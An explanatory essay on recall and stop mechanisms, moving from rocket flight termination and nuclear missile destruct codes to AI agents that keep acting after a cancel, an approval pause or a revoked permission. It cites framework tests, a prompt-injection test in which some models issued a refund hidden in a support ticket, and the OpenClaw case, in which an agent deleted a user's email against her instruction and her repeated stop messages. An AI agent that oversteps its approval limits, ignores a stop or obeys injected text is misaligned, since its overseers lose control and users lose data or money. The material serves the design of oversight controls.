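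The onboard computer also works when the rocket is beyond the horizon, and it uses no radio command that someone could jam or forge. Launches can follow each other faster, because staff at the launch site often needed 72 hours to set up the ground equipment for a different rocket.

But the rocket's tracking equipment is now part of the termination system, so the Range Commanders Council applies its survivability rules to that equipment too. Nobody on the ground can correct a badly drawn limit after lift-off. An officer can use judgement, though this isn't always an advantage. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket veered off course seconds after lift-off and crashed near a village. It had a termination system, but a retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that China had decided not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. The government reported six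 deaths, but independent reports suggest there were hundreds.

### A healthy rocket over New Zealand

The first Electron, a small rocket built by Rocket Lab, took off from New Zealand on 25 May 2017. Four minutes later, when the rocket was at an altitude of 224 km, a contractor's ground equipment temporarily lost contact with it. Safety officials followed their procedures and ended the flight. Rocket Lab called the cause a "data loss time out", according to eCommerceNews New Zealand.

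The contractor had not enabled forward error correction, according to NBR's *Rocket Lab reveals result of investigation into first test launch* (2017). This method adds extra bits to transmitted data so that the receiver can repair damage. Without it, the contractor's equipment reported a wrong position. Peter Beck, Rocket Lab's head, told SpaceNews that the flight had ended because of "an incorrect tick box". Rocket Lab's own equipment received data throughout, which showed a normal flight.

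Electron carried no explosives to destroy it in flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017) explains that the rocket's system shuts down the engines instead. Electron then broke up as it fell back into the atmosphere, according to the NZ Herald. The Range Commanders Council allows such a shutdown-only system if the risk from an intact rocket hitting the surface would be acceptable.

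The time-out worked like an expiring lease, because the officials treated silence as a reason to stop. Similarly, the council's standard requires an unmanned aircraft without an autopilot to become unable to glide if it loses its control link, so that it falls inside the evacuated area.

Rocket Lab called the fix simple and told Defense Daily that it had put corrective procedures in place. This account of the failure comes from the company, though the FAA oversaw the investigation. Correct settings would have saved this rocket, but the next configuration error may be different. A second tracking source would help more, if the procedures let officials continue a flight that either source shows to be normal. The launch company should not own the second source, because it loses its rocket if the flight ends. Moving the termination decision on board the rocket also avoids depending on a ground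 receiver. In January 2023, an Electron carried a test of NASA's software for autonomous termination.

### Forty seconds over the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from the coast of Texas. The rocket strayed off course, lost altitude and began to tumble. Its autonomous system issued a destruct command, and all the detonators fired as expected, according to a SpaceX statement reproduced by the website Tesla Oracle. But the rocket kept tumbling in one piece for about 40 seconds before it broke up, 237 seconds after engine ignition.

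The system therefore detected the problem, made the right decision and carried out its command, but the stop still failed for 40 seconds. A rocket falling at 300 m/s covers 12 km in that time. A safety officer who received a correct report that the detonators had fired still would not have known whether the tanks were open.

Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said that the system took far too long to rupture the tanks and needed a much longer detonating cord, a tube filled with explosive. He said the thicker air lower down had probably helped to destroy the rocket. One engineer who studied the video noticed gas venting just after three minutes, which fits the time of the command. The charges may have made too small a hole, but SpaceX has not clarified how much they contributed to the rocket's destruction.

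The FAA (2023) closed the investigation that September with a list of 63 corrective actions for SpaceX, including more analysis and testing of the destruct system. SpaceX said it had improved and requalified the system, and it began installing a new one on the second Starship mid-month.

Fortune (2024), citing SpaceX, reports that on the second flight, in November 2023, fires cut the connections between the upper stage's flight computers and the stage destroyed itself. This suggests that the new charges can break up the upper stage. The flight gives little evidence about the booster's charges, because the booster exploded after an engine failure.

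### Why the deployed missiles have no destruct command

US forces use termination systems when they test nuclear missiles without warheads. In July 2011, for example, officials at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California destroyed an unarmed Minuteman after it went off course.

The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to put the same equipment on operational missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the author Eric Schlosser's explanation that SAC feared the Soviets might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, who led SAC, objected that such a device would let people with inside knowledge turn the weapons into duds.

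The safeguards are instead concentrated before launch. The Arms Control Association notes that the Air Force's many software safeguards make it far easier to block a launch than to enable one. These safeguards are mainly there to prevent a launch that nobody has authorised. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes what happens after a president has given the order, when the command system is designed to enable the use of nuclear weapons quickly, not to block it. Neither the safeguards nor the design of the command system helps once a missile has been launched by mistake.

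### Frankel's case for destruction after launch

The physicist Sherman Frankel thought this gap was unnecessary. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, cites a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised that, after an accident with one of its nuclear weapons, it would make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it before it caused damage. Neither side had deployed any means of doing this to a missile in flight, as far as he could establish for the United States. He searched archives and asked former officials, and found no sign that the US government had studied the question.

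In Frankel's design, satellites or sensors near the silo detect the launch. The people with the authority to launch decide whether it was a mistake, and satellites relay a destruct code to the warhead in space. The destruction has to be visible. Disarming the warhead silently would be cheaper, but the target country could not verify this and might retaliate. Frankel considers a conventional explosion, which someone could fake, and a very weak nuclear one, which satellites could confirm from its X-rays. A cruise missile could turn away and climb to where radar can see it.

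He then answers the fear that an enemy might use the codes:

- **Guessing.** The code is a random number of 32 bits, and the missile accepts only a few tries. Even with 100 tries, an enemy would succeed about once in 43 million attempts.
- **Interception.** Each missile site regularly generates new codes and encrypts them with a random key before sending them to the control centre. An eavesdropper receives only another random number.
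- **Theft.** Several centres each hold some of the codes, or parts of each code, so a spy in one of them can't disarm the whole force.

Frankel concedes that some risk of espionage will always remain, and quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as saying that "the President would want to be told that there is no risk". He proposes a "disable code" that permanently switches off a missile's destruct system. Leaders would send it once they had irrevocably decided on an attack, making any stolen destruct code useless.

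The disable code is a good idea, but a missile in flight may not receive it, and then a stolen destruct code would still work. Frankel also allows leaders to send the disable code before the launch order, which seems better for a missile in a silo because it can confirm the change over a cable. He suggests keeping the disable codes high in the chain of command, so that whoever launches a missile without permission can't also make it unstoppable.

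Frankel doesn't discuss jamming, but his figures suggest that it would be fairly easy. He calculates that a satellite in a high orbit, 42,000 km from the Earth's centre, would need about 12 watts to reach the warheads. By the same formula, a jammer with a simple antenna 2,000 km from a warhead could match that signal with about 4 watts, if its operator knew the frequency. But jamming can only prevent a recall, not destroy a missile, and the country under attack would want the recall to work.

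Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the idea mainly because the extra parts might make their missiles less reliable. But they somewhat preferred it to locks on their weapons, because a commander could still fire. Frankel asked both governments to study the proposal, but no public record shows that either built such a system.

### Bombers that turn back

Bombers don't need a destruct command, because their crews can come home. Strategic Air Command (SAC) also arranged their flights so that coming home didn't depend on a recall message. Under a procedure it first called "fail safe" and later "positive control", bombers could take off on a warning and fly to a fixed point well outside enemy territory. They turned back there unless they received a genuine order to proceed, so a crew with a broken radio would turn back too.

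A false warning like NORAD's in 1980 could therefore put bombers in the air without committing anyone to an attack. For a bomber, the point of no return, after which the commander can no longer count on stopping the action, came hours after take-off. A missile reaches that point at launch, about half an hour before impact.

Under positive control, an enemy can stop the attack by blocking the order to proceed. SAC had the same worry about destruct codes, but it accepted the risk with positive control. It could send the order over several radio systems, and it had missiles that didn't depend on a message in flight.

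### When a recall channel is worth having

A designer can weigh a recall channel by comparing the harm it is likely to prevent with the harm it is likely to cause:

p_w · s · H_w > p_f · H_f

Here p_w is the chance that an action under way is wrong, s is the chance that a recall stops it in time, and H_w is the harm it would otherwise do. The chance of a false or hostile recall is p_f, and the harm it does is H_f.

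For an uncrewed rocket, the comparison is easy. If one test flight in 50 heads for a populated area and would kill ten people on average if not stopped, a system that works 99% of the time saves about 0.2 lives per flight. A false termination in one flight in 100 would destroy a rocket but kill no one. With astronauts on board, H_f is much larger, so the Range Commanders Council provides for a delay between engine shutdown and destruction to let the crew escape.

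For nuclear missiles, nobody can measure either probability. The harm of a hostile recall could also be very large, since one leak might disable many missiles at once. An enemy who expects this may be less afraid to attack. Frankel's separate codes reduce H_f and his disable code reduces p_f, both on the right side of the inequality. Bundy's president, who wants no risk, would reject any recall channel. That standard seems poor because it ignores the risk on the left side, which isn't zero either.

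A better objection is that a recall channel may change p_w. Frankel argues that the channel would give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether a warning is real, which would make it more credible that they would launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. He finds the worry that a president might launch missiles as a bluff unrealistic.

Suppose leaders would launch on one of 100 convincing false warnings if they could not recall their missiles, and on ten if they could. If the recall fails once in 20 launches, an average of 0.5 mistaken attacks would go ahead, compared with one if there were no recall. If it fails once in five, two would go ahead. In this example, a recall makes the world safer only if it fails less than one time in ten, and Starship's charges show that such reliability can't be taken for granted.

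### Committing late

A recall is less necessary if the irreversible step comes as late as possible. The Space Shuttle had three liquid-fuel engines, which its computers could shut down, and two solid boosters, which nobody could switch off once they were burning. The liquid engines started 6.6 seconds before the boosters so that the computers could check them while the Shuttle was still bolted to the pad. Five times, the computers found a fault and shut the engines down. Shutting them down a second after the boosters had ignited would have been far more dangerous.

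Staged arming divides one irreversible step into several and requires a separate condition for each. According to War on the Rocks, many nuclear weapons have a permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps the warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1990 Frankel complained that thousands of US naval weapons still lacked these locks, but the later War on the Rocks article includes submarine-launched missiles among the weapons that have them. Modern warheads on land-based missiles also arm only in flight, so a stray signal can't detonate one in its silo.

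These stages prevent many accidents, but they all end at or shortly after launch. If a crew unlocks and fires a missile on a mistaken order, the missile meets each condition in turn and the warhead arms as designed. To prevent this, the last stage would have to require something that a mistaken launch can't supply, such as a fresh order from the ground, but an enemy could block that order.

The delivery drone from the earlier example can use this method at much lower risk. It takes off with permission only to fly to the house, and needs a new order to lower the parcel once it is hovering above the garden. If the operator sees children or the link drops, no order arrives and the drone carries the parcel home. The drawback is a wasted trip whenever the link fails before the order arrives.

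## Why can an AI agent go on acting after it is stopped?

An AI agent can also commit late, like the drone that needs a new order before it lowers the parcel. Suppose the delivery company uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent can look up orders by itself, but a manager has to approve every refund and can cancel the agent's work at any time. Both controls depend on the software between the model and the bank, which often stops less than the manager would expect from the buttons.

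### From a proposal to a payment

A language model only produces text. To issue a refund, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and its inputs, such as "refund, order 5512, €40". A surrounding program, usually built with a ready-made agent framework, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model proposes no more tool calls.

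A model can also propose several calls at once. For one complaint, it might request the refund, look up the driver's notes, and email the customer to say the money is on its way. The program saves time by running these calls in parallel. It may give each call its own thread, a line of work that runs alongside the rest of the program, or put it in a queue for another computer to run.

Closing an AI agent's program doesn't stop work the agent has already sent to other systems. Suppose the agent has put 600 refunds in a queue, and a separate server pays two per second. If a manager closes the agent after a minute, the server has paid 120 customers and will pay the other 480 over the next four minutes. To prevent those payments, the manager has to stop the server or empty the queue. If the agent has sent work to several services, the revocation has to reach each of them.

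Cancelling a run while the program stays open can also leave work running. Python, the language of many agent frameworks, has no safe way to end a running thread from outside. The framework can stop waiting for the thread and report the run as cancelled while the thread continues and, for example, sends a payment.

### Six frameworks tested without a model

*Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint by Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London, measures such failures in six open-source frameworks. Its basic tests are small programs that replace the agent's steps with ordinary functions, use no language model, and log every action. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, such as a log entry that appears between an approval request and the decision. Without a model, the tests have no randomness, so a failure must come from the framework or the way the test uses it.

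The most serious failure occurs when several actions run in parallel and one of them needs approval, because the framework pauses only that one. In the complaint example, the customer gets an email promising the refund while the manager is still reading the request. The manager couldn't prevent this by deciding faster, because the framework completes the other actions before it returns control to the program that can relay the decision.

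Approving a request can also make an agent repeat an action. After an approval, LangGraph restarts the interrupted function from the top. If the function booked a courier before it asked for approval, it books another one. LangGraph's documentation warns about the restart.

The remaining two failures are effects that land after the program has reported a cancellation or a timeout. Khan's results for all four are:

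| Framework | Parallel action runs during approval pause | Action repeats on resume | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
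| CrewAI | Has no approval before the action | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout only after the effect |

A "yes" under cancellation doesn't mean that every tool can be interrupted. *Airlock* reported that OpenAI's toolkit interrupts only tools that regularly hand back control, and Khan found the same in three of the Python frameworks, including OpenAI's. The manager pressing "cancel" can't see whether the running tool is one of these. In JavaScript, even tools that regularly hand back control completed their actions after being cancelled.

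The "no" entries show that framework designers can avoid some of these failures. Three frameworks keep a record of completed work, so they don't repeat it. OpenAI's toolkit doesn't let programmers attach its timeout to a tool that it can't interrupt, so they must deal with the problem before the agent runs.

Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, because companies might adopt it as a remedy. It prevented repeated actions, but a parallel action still ran while the job waited for approval, a case that Temporal's guarantees don't cover. Temporal delivers cancellations through the heartbeats that a tool sends, so a tool that sent heartbeats stopped when it was cancelled, while an otherwise identical tool that sent none completed its action.

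Whether an action takes effect while a workflow is paused for approval depends largely on where the approval request is placed. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the request, on a parallel branch, took effect during the pause, while none of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path did. A LangGraph developer can therefore prevent sensitive actions from running during the pause by putting each one behind its own approval. But the developer has to recognise which actions are sensitive, and may overlook that an email to a customer could promise money.

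### How often do models trigger the leak?

To test whether real models would cause the approval failure, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph and ran each model 100 times on each of three tasks. These tasks had already led models to propose a sensitive action and a harmless lookup together. When a model did so again, the workflow put the approval request on one branch and the sensitive action on another.

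The action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs:

- GPT-4o: 133 of 300
- Llama 3.3 70B: 56 of 300
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 26 of 300
- DeepSeek: none of 300

Every time a model proposed the combination, the leak followed. Khan points out that this follows from the earlier tests, since LangGraph runs everything in a step before it pauses. The 18% overall rate therefore mainly measures how often these models combine calls on tasks chosen because they make it likely. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, account for 189 of the 215 leaks.

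On ordinary tasks, models mostly avoided putting a sensitive action and a harmless lookup in the same set of calls. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, other researchers' set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. The models proposed 71 sets of calls that included a sensitive action, and none of these also contained a harmless lookup. The models tended to collect information in parallel and then act one step at a time. GPT-4o combined two or more sensitive actions in nine of its 52 sets, but Claude never did.

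Whether a model requests several actions at once depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Jobs with several actions are common enough to matter. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of the 115 retail tasks need at least two changes to the records.

There is less evidence from everyday use. Khan found 13 public bug reports of a stop or approval failing in one of these frameworks, including a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after it was cancelled. Users have independently run into repeated actions and failed cancellations, but no user in these reports described an action going ahead during an approval pause. So far, that failure has been found only in tests. Khan plausibly suggests that operators may not notice when it happens, or may blame the tool.

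One person wrote the preprint and designed both its tests and its proposed remedy. He reports the same results in at least three computing environments, but independent replication would be more convincing. It should require few resources, because the basic tests don't need access to a model.

### A gate outside the framework

A framework could close the approval gap by holding back all sensitive actions in a step until the manager has decided on every request in it. The agent would be slower, and every framework would need its own fix. Khan instead moves the decision into a separate program, called SoundGate. Before a tool acts, it submits the action to the gate with the number of the run and a key that names the action, such as "refund, order 5512". The gate then applies these rules in order:

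1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse the repeat.
3. If the manager has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until the manager decides.
5. Otherwise, release it, and the tool carries it out.

A leftover thread can still run after a cancellation, but the gate rejects its payment, much as a storage server rejects a write with an old fencing token. Lookups continue while the gate holds a refund. In the 1,200 live runs, Khan also sent the same proposals through the gate, and no action took effect during a pause.

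Every retry has to reuse the same key, like the identifiers that keep a retried payment from going through twice. If two different refunds share a key, the gate blocks the second one, which is inconvenient but at least visible.

The gate works only if every action passes through it. If a programmer forgets to connect one tool, that tool can bypass all five rules. On Linux, the company can have the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except the gate. A forgotten tool then produces an error instead of a payment. The company also has to provide a route to the bank for the refunds the gate releases. Tools that write to a shared folder need a separate restriction because they don't use the network.

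The gate adds little delay. In 20 shop tasks from τ-bench, it added a median of 1.1 ms, and at most 3.3 ms, to each write (an action that changes a record), while a typical task took about 37 seconds. These figures exclude the minutes a manager might need to approve a write, because the test approved every write automatically. If the gate saves each decision to disk before answering, so that cancellations are not lost in a crash, the typical delay rises to about 7 to 11 ms.

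The gate released all 20 writes in that test, but eight tasks ended differently with the gate than without it, five worse and three better. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models. This is likely, since the gate refused nothing, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small loss in performance.

If the gate itself breaks down, the tools have to fail closed. That suits refunds, which can wait.

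### What MCP and A2A promise

The company may not control the tools its agent uses. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and results. The November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) makes cancellation optional. To cancel a request, the side that made it can send a notification with the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason. A newer draft lets only the client, which is the agent's side, cancel ordinary requests.

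A server that receives a cancellation request doesn't have to stop at once. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for Ruby, the software never forcibly ends a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to check periodically whether it has been cancelled. Once the server has registered the cancellation, it sends no result. If the tool was issuing a refund, for example, the agent isn't told whether the tool stopped early or completed the refund.

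In the newer form of the Model Context Protocol, a client cancels some requests by closing the connection, so a network failure can look like a cancellation. The protocol's *Cancellation*, a page for C# programmers, explains that a disconnection cancels the tool's work in "stateless" mode. In "stateful" mode, the cancellation signal is tied to the session, so a lost connection may leave the tool running.

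In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol introduced "tasks" for long jobs as an experimental feature. The client receives an identifier and asks for the result later, so it doesn't need to keep a request open. Closing the connection therefore can't stop the job, and the client needs another way to cancel it.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines how agents pass tasks to each other. It includes a cancel request, which returns the task with its current status, or a specific error if the task has reached a state in which the agent can't cancel it. But the protocol also lets agents cooperate without access to each other's memory or tools, so the agent that requested the cancellation can't check for itself whether the work has ended.

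A "canceled" status may therefore mean only that the other side has recorded the request to cancel. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the manual for one product that uses A2A, warns that this status "does not prove that an active worker has already stopped".

The defence company Anduril handles this more clearly in its software for assigning tasks to machines. According to Anduril's *CancelTask*, the software immediately cancels any task it hasn't yet sent to a machine. If the task has been sent, the machine decides whether it can still stop, and must return a rejection with an explanation if it can't. The operator still depends on the machine's own report, but can tell a refusal from a successful cancellation.

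### "STOP OPENCLAW"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried to stop an agent that was deleting her email. The agent, OpenClaw, is open source, runs on the user's own computer, and takes instructions through chat apps. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

Yue had told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was much larger and filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. OpenClaw then compacted the conversation, replacing older parts with a summary that omitted her instruction.

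The approval rule existed only as text in the conversation, so the compaction removed it. The Cambrian line's radio block centre lost its speed restrictions in a similar way when it restarted. A rule in the email tool, such as a setting that prevents deletion without confirmation, would have survived.

At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, and she ran to the computer to stop it there.

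Accounts differ on the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an automatically written summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes only an attempt to delete them. The evidence comes largely from Yue's own posts.

OpenClaw's developers released a new version within days. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), it recognised more phrases as stop commands, including "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that". The notes don't mention Yue, but they suggest that the version she used had treated at least two of her messages as ordinary conversation.

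According to *Command queue*, a page of OpenClaw's current manual, an ordinary message by default reaches the model only between steps, and tools already running finish first. One of the agent's commands in the screenshot carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If a single tool call ran that loop, the model may not have received Yue's messages until the loop ended. This is a guess, because the settings in February may have been different.

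The current version has a separate "/stop" command that doesn't wait for the model. It cancels queued messages before the active run, because if it canceled the run first, the queue could start new work in a session that was only half stopped. A run can continue after the user's app disconnects, so putting the phone away wouldn't have helped Yue.

### Undelivered, unenforced or disregarded

The OECD summary states that the agent ignored Yue's commands. People often describe such cases this way, but "ignored" can refer to three different faults, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

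Sometimes the stop command never reaches the component that can end the work. This explanation fits Yue's case best, because her messages reached OpenClaw but apparently not its stop function. Recognizing more stop phrases helps only users who happen to type one of them, and someone in a panic may type anything. A stop button that bypasses the conversation is more reliable, as long as it works from the user's phone as well as the computer at home.

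In Khan's cancellation tests, the framework received the stop and reported the run as cancelled, but a thread still completed its action. To prevent this, the company needs either a check at the point where the action takes effect, such as the gate, or a tool that it can interrupt. A better stop button would not help, because the stop did reach the framework.

A model can also receive a stop as text and disregard it, because nothing forces its next proposal to follow the message. Models vary widely in how much weight they give to a piece of text. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket, GPT-4o proposed the refund together with harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. Khan's test measured how readily models follow an instruction they should ignore, not how often they ignore a stop, but in either case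 an operator who relies on the model alone gets protection that varies by model.

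## When is a revocation complete across many services?

A gate can block a cancelled refund if every action passes through it, but a large company usually has many gates. Suppose the delivery company's complaints agent uses eight services, including the bank, the order database and a courier firm, each with its own tool gateway. A manager gives the agent permission to settle complaints, and the agent passes part of that permission to a second agent that books couriers. Checking every action with the company's login server would be slow, so each gateway stores the answer "allowed" for a while, which engineers call caching.

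When the manager revokes the permission, the login server changes one record. The gateways still hold eight cached answers, and the courier agent still holds its share of the permission. The manager's screen might show "revoked" when the record changes, when the message goes out, or when a recipient confirms receiving it. In all three cases, a gateway may still be paying refunds.

### From C0 to C5

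Liu and colleagues split the path of a revocation into six stages. In their design, a transmitter sends the revocation to several receivers, and each receiver passes it on to its own group of gateways.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer of the permission has recorded the revocation | Nobody else knows about it |
| C1 | The transmitter has stored a signed message, ready to send | The message may never arrive |
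| C2 | The receiver has confirmed delivery | The receiver may lose the message in a crash |
| C3 | The receiver has checked the message and stored it permanently | The receiver may fail to pass it on |
| C4 | Every gateway has switched to refusing and returned a receipt | An action may already have got through |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred at any gateway during a set observation period | An effect may come later, or through a gateway nobody listed |

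They count a revocation as complete only if the issuer has recorded it and every gateway g has passed the last two stages:

complete = C0 and, for every g, C4(g) and C5(g)

C1 to C3 help to find where a revocation got stuck, but they can't prove that any gateway enforced it. Suppose an observer sees all the evidence up to C3 and nothing later. Every gateway may then enforce the revocation, or the connection between a receiver and one gateway may fail, so that the gateway keeps its cached "allowed" and lets a refund through. The observer has the same evidence in both cases and so must give the same answer. "Complete" would be wrong in the second case, and any other answer would fail to certify the successful revocation in the first.

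An observer needs the later evidence unless it makes an extra assumption, such as that the gateways refuse everything after a minute without a message from their receiver. That rule would turn each cached answer into a lease.

### One receiver cut off from its gateways

Liu and colleagues tested the gap on 16 cloud computers. Eight ran gateways, and two ran receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The rest ran Keycloak (an open-source login server) and its database, two services that the agents called, the program that made the calls, and a program that caused the fault.

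In each phase of the test, the researchers logged a user out of Keycloak, which sent a signed revocation to both receivers. They then made 225 calls that the revocation should have blocked. Each call that got through created a file or a database row, and the researchers counted those files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' responses.

With everything working, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The researchers then added a firewall rule that blocked only the connections between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still confirmed delivery and stored the message, so the revocation reached C3, but 112 of the 225 calls took effect. After the researchers removed the rule, the receiver passed the revocation on, and the gateways again refused every call.

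The researchers ran this 30 times, then another 30 times on a second set of 16 computers, and got exactly 112 every time. Their setup fixed that number in advance, because the program assigned calls to the gateways in rotation and gave each of the four isolated gateways 28 calls, for a total of 112. If the isolated receiver had been responsible for two gateways, the count would have been 56. The 49.8% is therefore the share of the work that lay behind the broken link. It doesn't measure how often such links break in practice.

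The experiment shows that a widely used login server can have confirmation of delivery while half the gateways let everything through. The researchers wrote the receivers and gateways themselves, so they repeated the test on one computer with Open Policy Agent, permission-checking software by other developers, and found the same gap between confirmed delivery and enforcement.

Confirming delivery can make the problem harder to repair. Once a receiver acknowledges a revocation, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer keeps it in the queue. In a separate test, a receiver that fetched its messages from Keycloak got a revocation that was still waiting, but fetching can't recover one that a receiver has already acknowledged. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a revocation pending until the gateways report that they enforce it, or starting a repair whenever a gateway's receipt is missing.

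### The same fault with a live agent

Those 225 calls came from a fixed list, but a real agent reacts to what happens, so Liu and colleagues also used an existing test agent running GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, on ten tasks with files and databases. They ran each task twice with working gateways and twice with the revocation stuck at the receiver. In each run, they revoked the agent's permission after its first tool call had finished but before it saw the result.

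With working gateways, the agent made 31 more calls across the 20 runs. The gateways refused them all, and nothing changed. With the revocation stuck, the agent made 344 more calls, which all went through and caused 145 effects.

The two call counts differ partly because an agent that keeps getting refused tends to give up. The agent also completed only four of the study's 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation, so many of the 145 effects may have come from failed attempts. A more capable agent could cause fewer but more consequential effects, or get much further before anyone notices.

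### Who may declare it complete

Liu and colleagues wrote a monitoring program that applies their definition. Before it starts, someone has to specify the gateways, the calls to watch and the observation period. The program then reports that the revocation is complete within those limits, that only some gateways have enforced it, that evidence is missing, or that a forbidden action got through. A forbidden action still counts as a violation if a receipt arrives late.

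The researchers compared the full definition with simpler rules on eight prepared cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that treats a revocation as complete once the receiver has stored it classified all eight as complete. A rule that waits for every gateway's receipt was wrong in five cases, and the full definition in none. Because the researchers prepared both the cases and the program, the perfect score mainly shows that the program follows its own rules.

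Under this definition, if the observation period is ten minutes, the manager has to wait ten minutes to learn that the revocation worked, though a violation can show up at once. The program also checks only the gateways on its list. If a contractor set up a ninth gateway and told nobody, the program can report completion while that gateway still pays refunds.

### The van that still comes

A gateway's refusal doesn't stop work that another service accepted earlier. Zhu and Wang base their definition of a finished revocation on such a case, which fits the delivery company well.

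Suppose the complaints agent reserves a van with the courier firm. It then puts a message in a queue, telling a separate worker program to turn the reservation into a paid booking. The manager cancels the agent's run, revokes its access token and sees its process exit. A minute later the worker reads the message and books the van. The worker uses its own login at the courier firm, so nobody checks the agent's revoked token.

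Zhu and Wang call a permission quiescent once nothing can cause a new effect on the strength of it and there is a record of everything that took effect before. Their procedure for getting there has four main steps:

1. The issuer permanently retires the current version of the permission. From then on, nobody can pass it on or extend it.
2. Every service that can cause an effect installs a fence, a rule that refuses any request based on the retired version. This works much like a fencing token.
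3. Each service accounts for everything that carried the permission, such as tasks, tokens, timers, queued messages and reservations. Each item must have ended, expired, met a refusal, moved to somebody else's permission, or taken effect before the fence, with a receipt to prove it.
4. The services match every message that passed between them with exactly one final reply.

The fourth step is needed because separate reports of "nothing left" can all be true when made and still miss a message in transit. For example, the complaints system can report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a booking to the courier firm, and the courier firm can then report an empty incoming queue just before the booking arrives.

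Zhu and Wang also tested whether retiring the permission is enough without the fence. Their test program scheduled an action, then tried to stop it. The action still took effect after a cancellation alone, and after they retired the permission without installing a fence. With the fence in place, the receiving program rejected the action, even after a restart. The test used no outside services, and the action's only effect was a record in a file. The results support the logic of the procedure, but a real courier firm or bank may not offer the controls the procedure needs.

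### Quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate

The procedure ends in one of three verdicts. *Quiescent* means the evidence is complete and nothing remains open. *Not quiescent* means somebody has found a specific problem, such as a timer that can still start a booking. *Indeterminate* means evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because the courier firm hasn't answered.

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If the bank reports a live payment order and the courier firm doesn't respond, the verdict is "not quiescent", and the manager knows to start with the bank. Silence never counts as success, however long it lasts. Zhu and Wang also rule out deciding by a majority of services or by the agent's own claim that it has stopped.

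This is strict, and one service can hold up the whole verdict. If the courier firm offers no fence, no reliable expiry time and no way to look up what happened to a message, the verdict stays indeterminate indefinitely, though the manager would still learn which company to telephone. Such cases may be common, since agent protocols such as MCP and A2A guarantee only an attempt to cancel.

Some activity may continue in a "quiescent" system, and past effects may remain. For example, a van that the worker booked before the fence went up will still come.

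### Work that somebody else authorised

Shutting down every agent and program that the complaints agent ever used would be the simplest way to be sure the revocation is complete. But if the courier agent also works for the returns department, shutting it down would strand customers whose returns have nothing to do with the complaint. Managers who expect such damage may hesitate to revoke anything.

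Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out exactly who should lose authority when someone withdraws one delegation. (Liu and Yu also wrote the C0 to C5 study.) They draw the delegations as arrows between agents, starting from the people or systems that grant authority in the first place. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it. If e is the withdrawn arrow and G the whole diagram, the agents that lose authority are

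T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

where "reach" is the set of agents that a path leads to. The minus sign removes those that some other path still reaches.

Suppose complaints and returns both delegate to the courier agent, which delegates to a label-printing agent. If complaints withdraws its delegation, both agents should keep running because they still have authority through returns. A system that cancels everything below the withdrawn delegation would wrongly stop them. If complaints was instead the only source of authority and the printing agent belongs to another company, a system that cleans up only its own records stops the courier agent but leaves the printing agent running without authority.

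A program must calculate the effect of simultaneous withdrawals together. If complaints and returns both withdraw their delegations, neither withdrawal alone leaves the courier agent without authority, but together they remove every path through which it receives authority. A program that evaluates each withdrawal separately and combines the results therefore stops no agents. In about 21% of nearly 40,000 groups of withdrawals in randomly generated diagrams, this method missed at least one agent.

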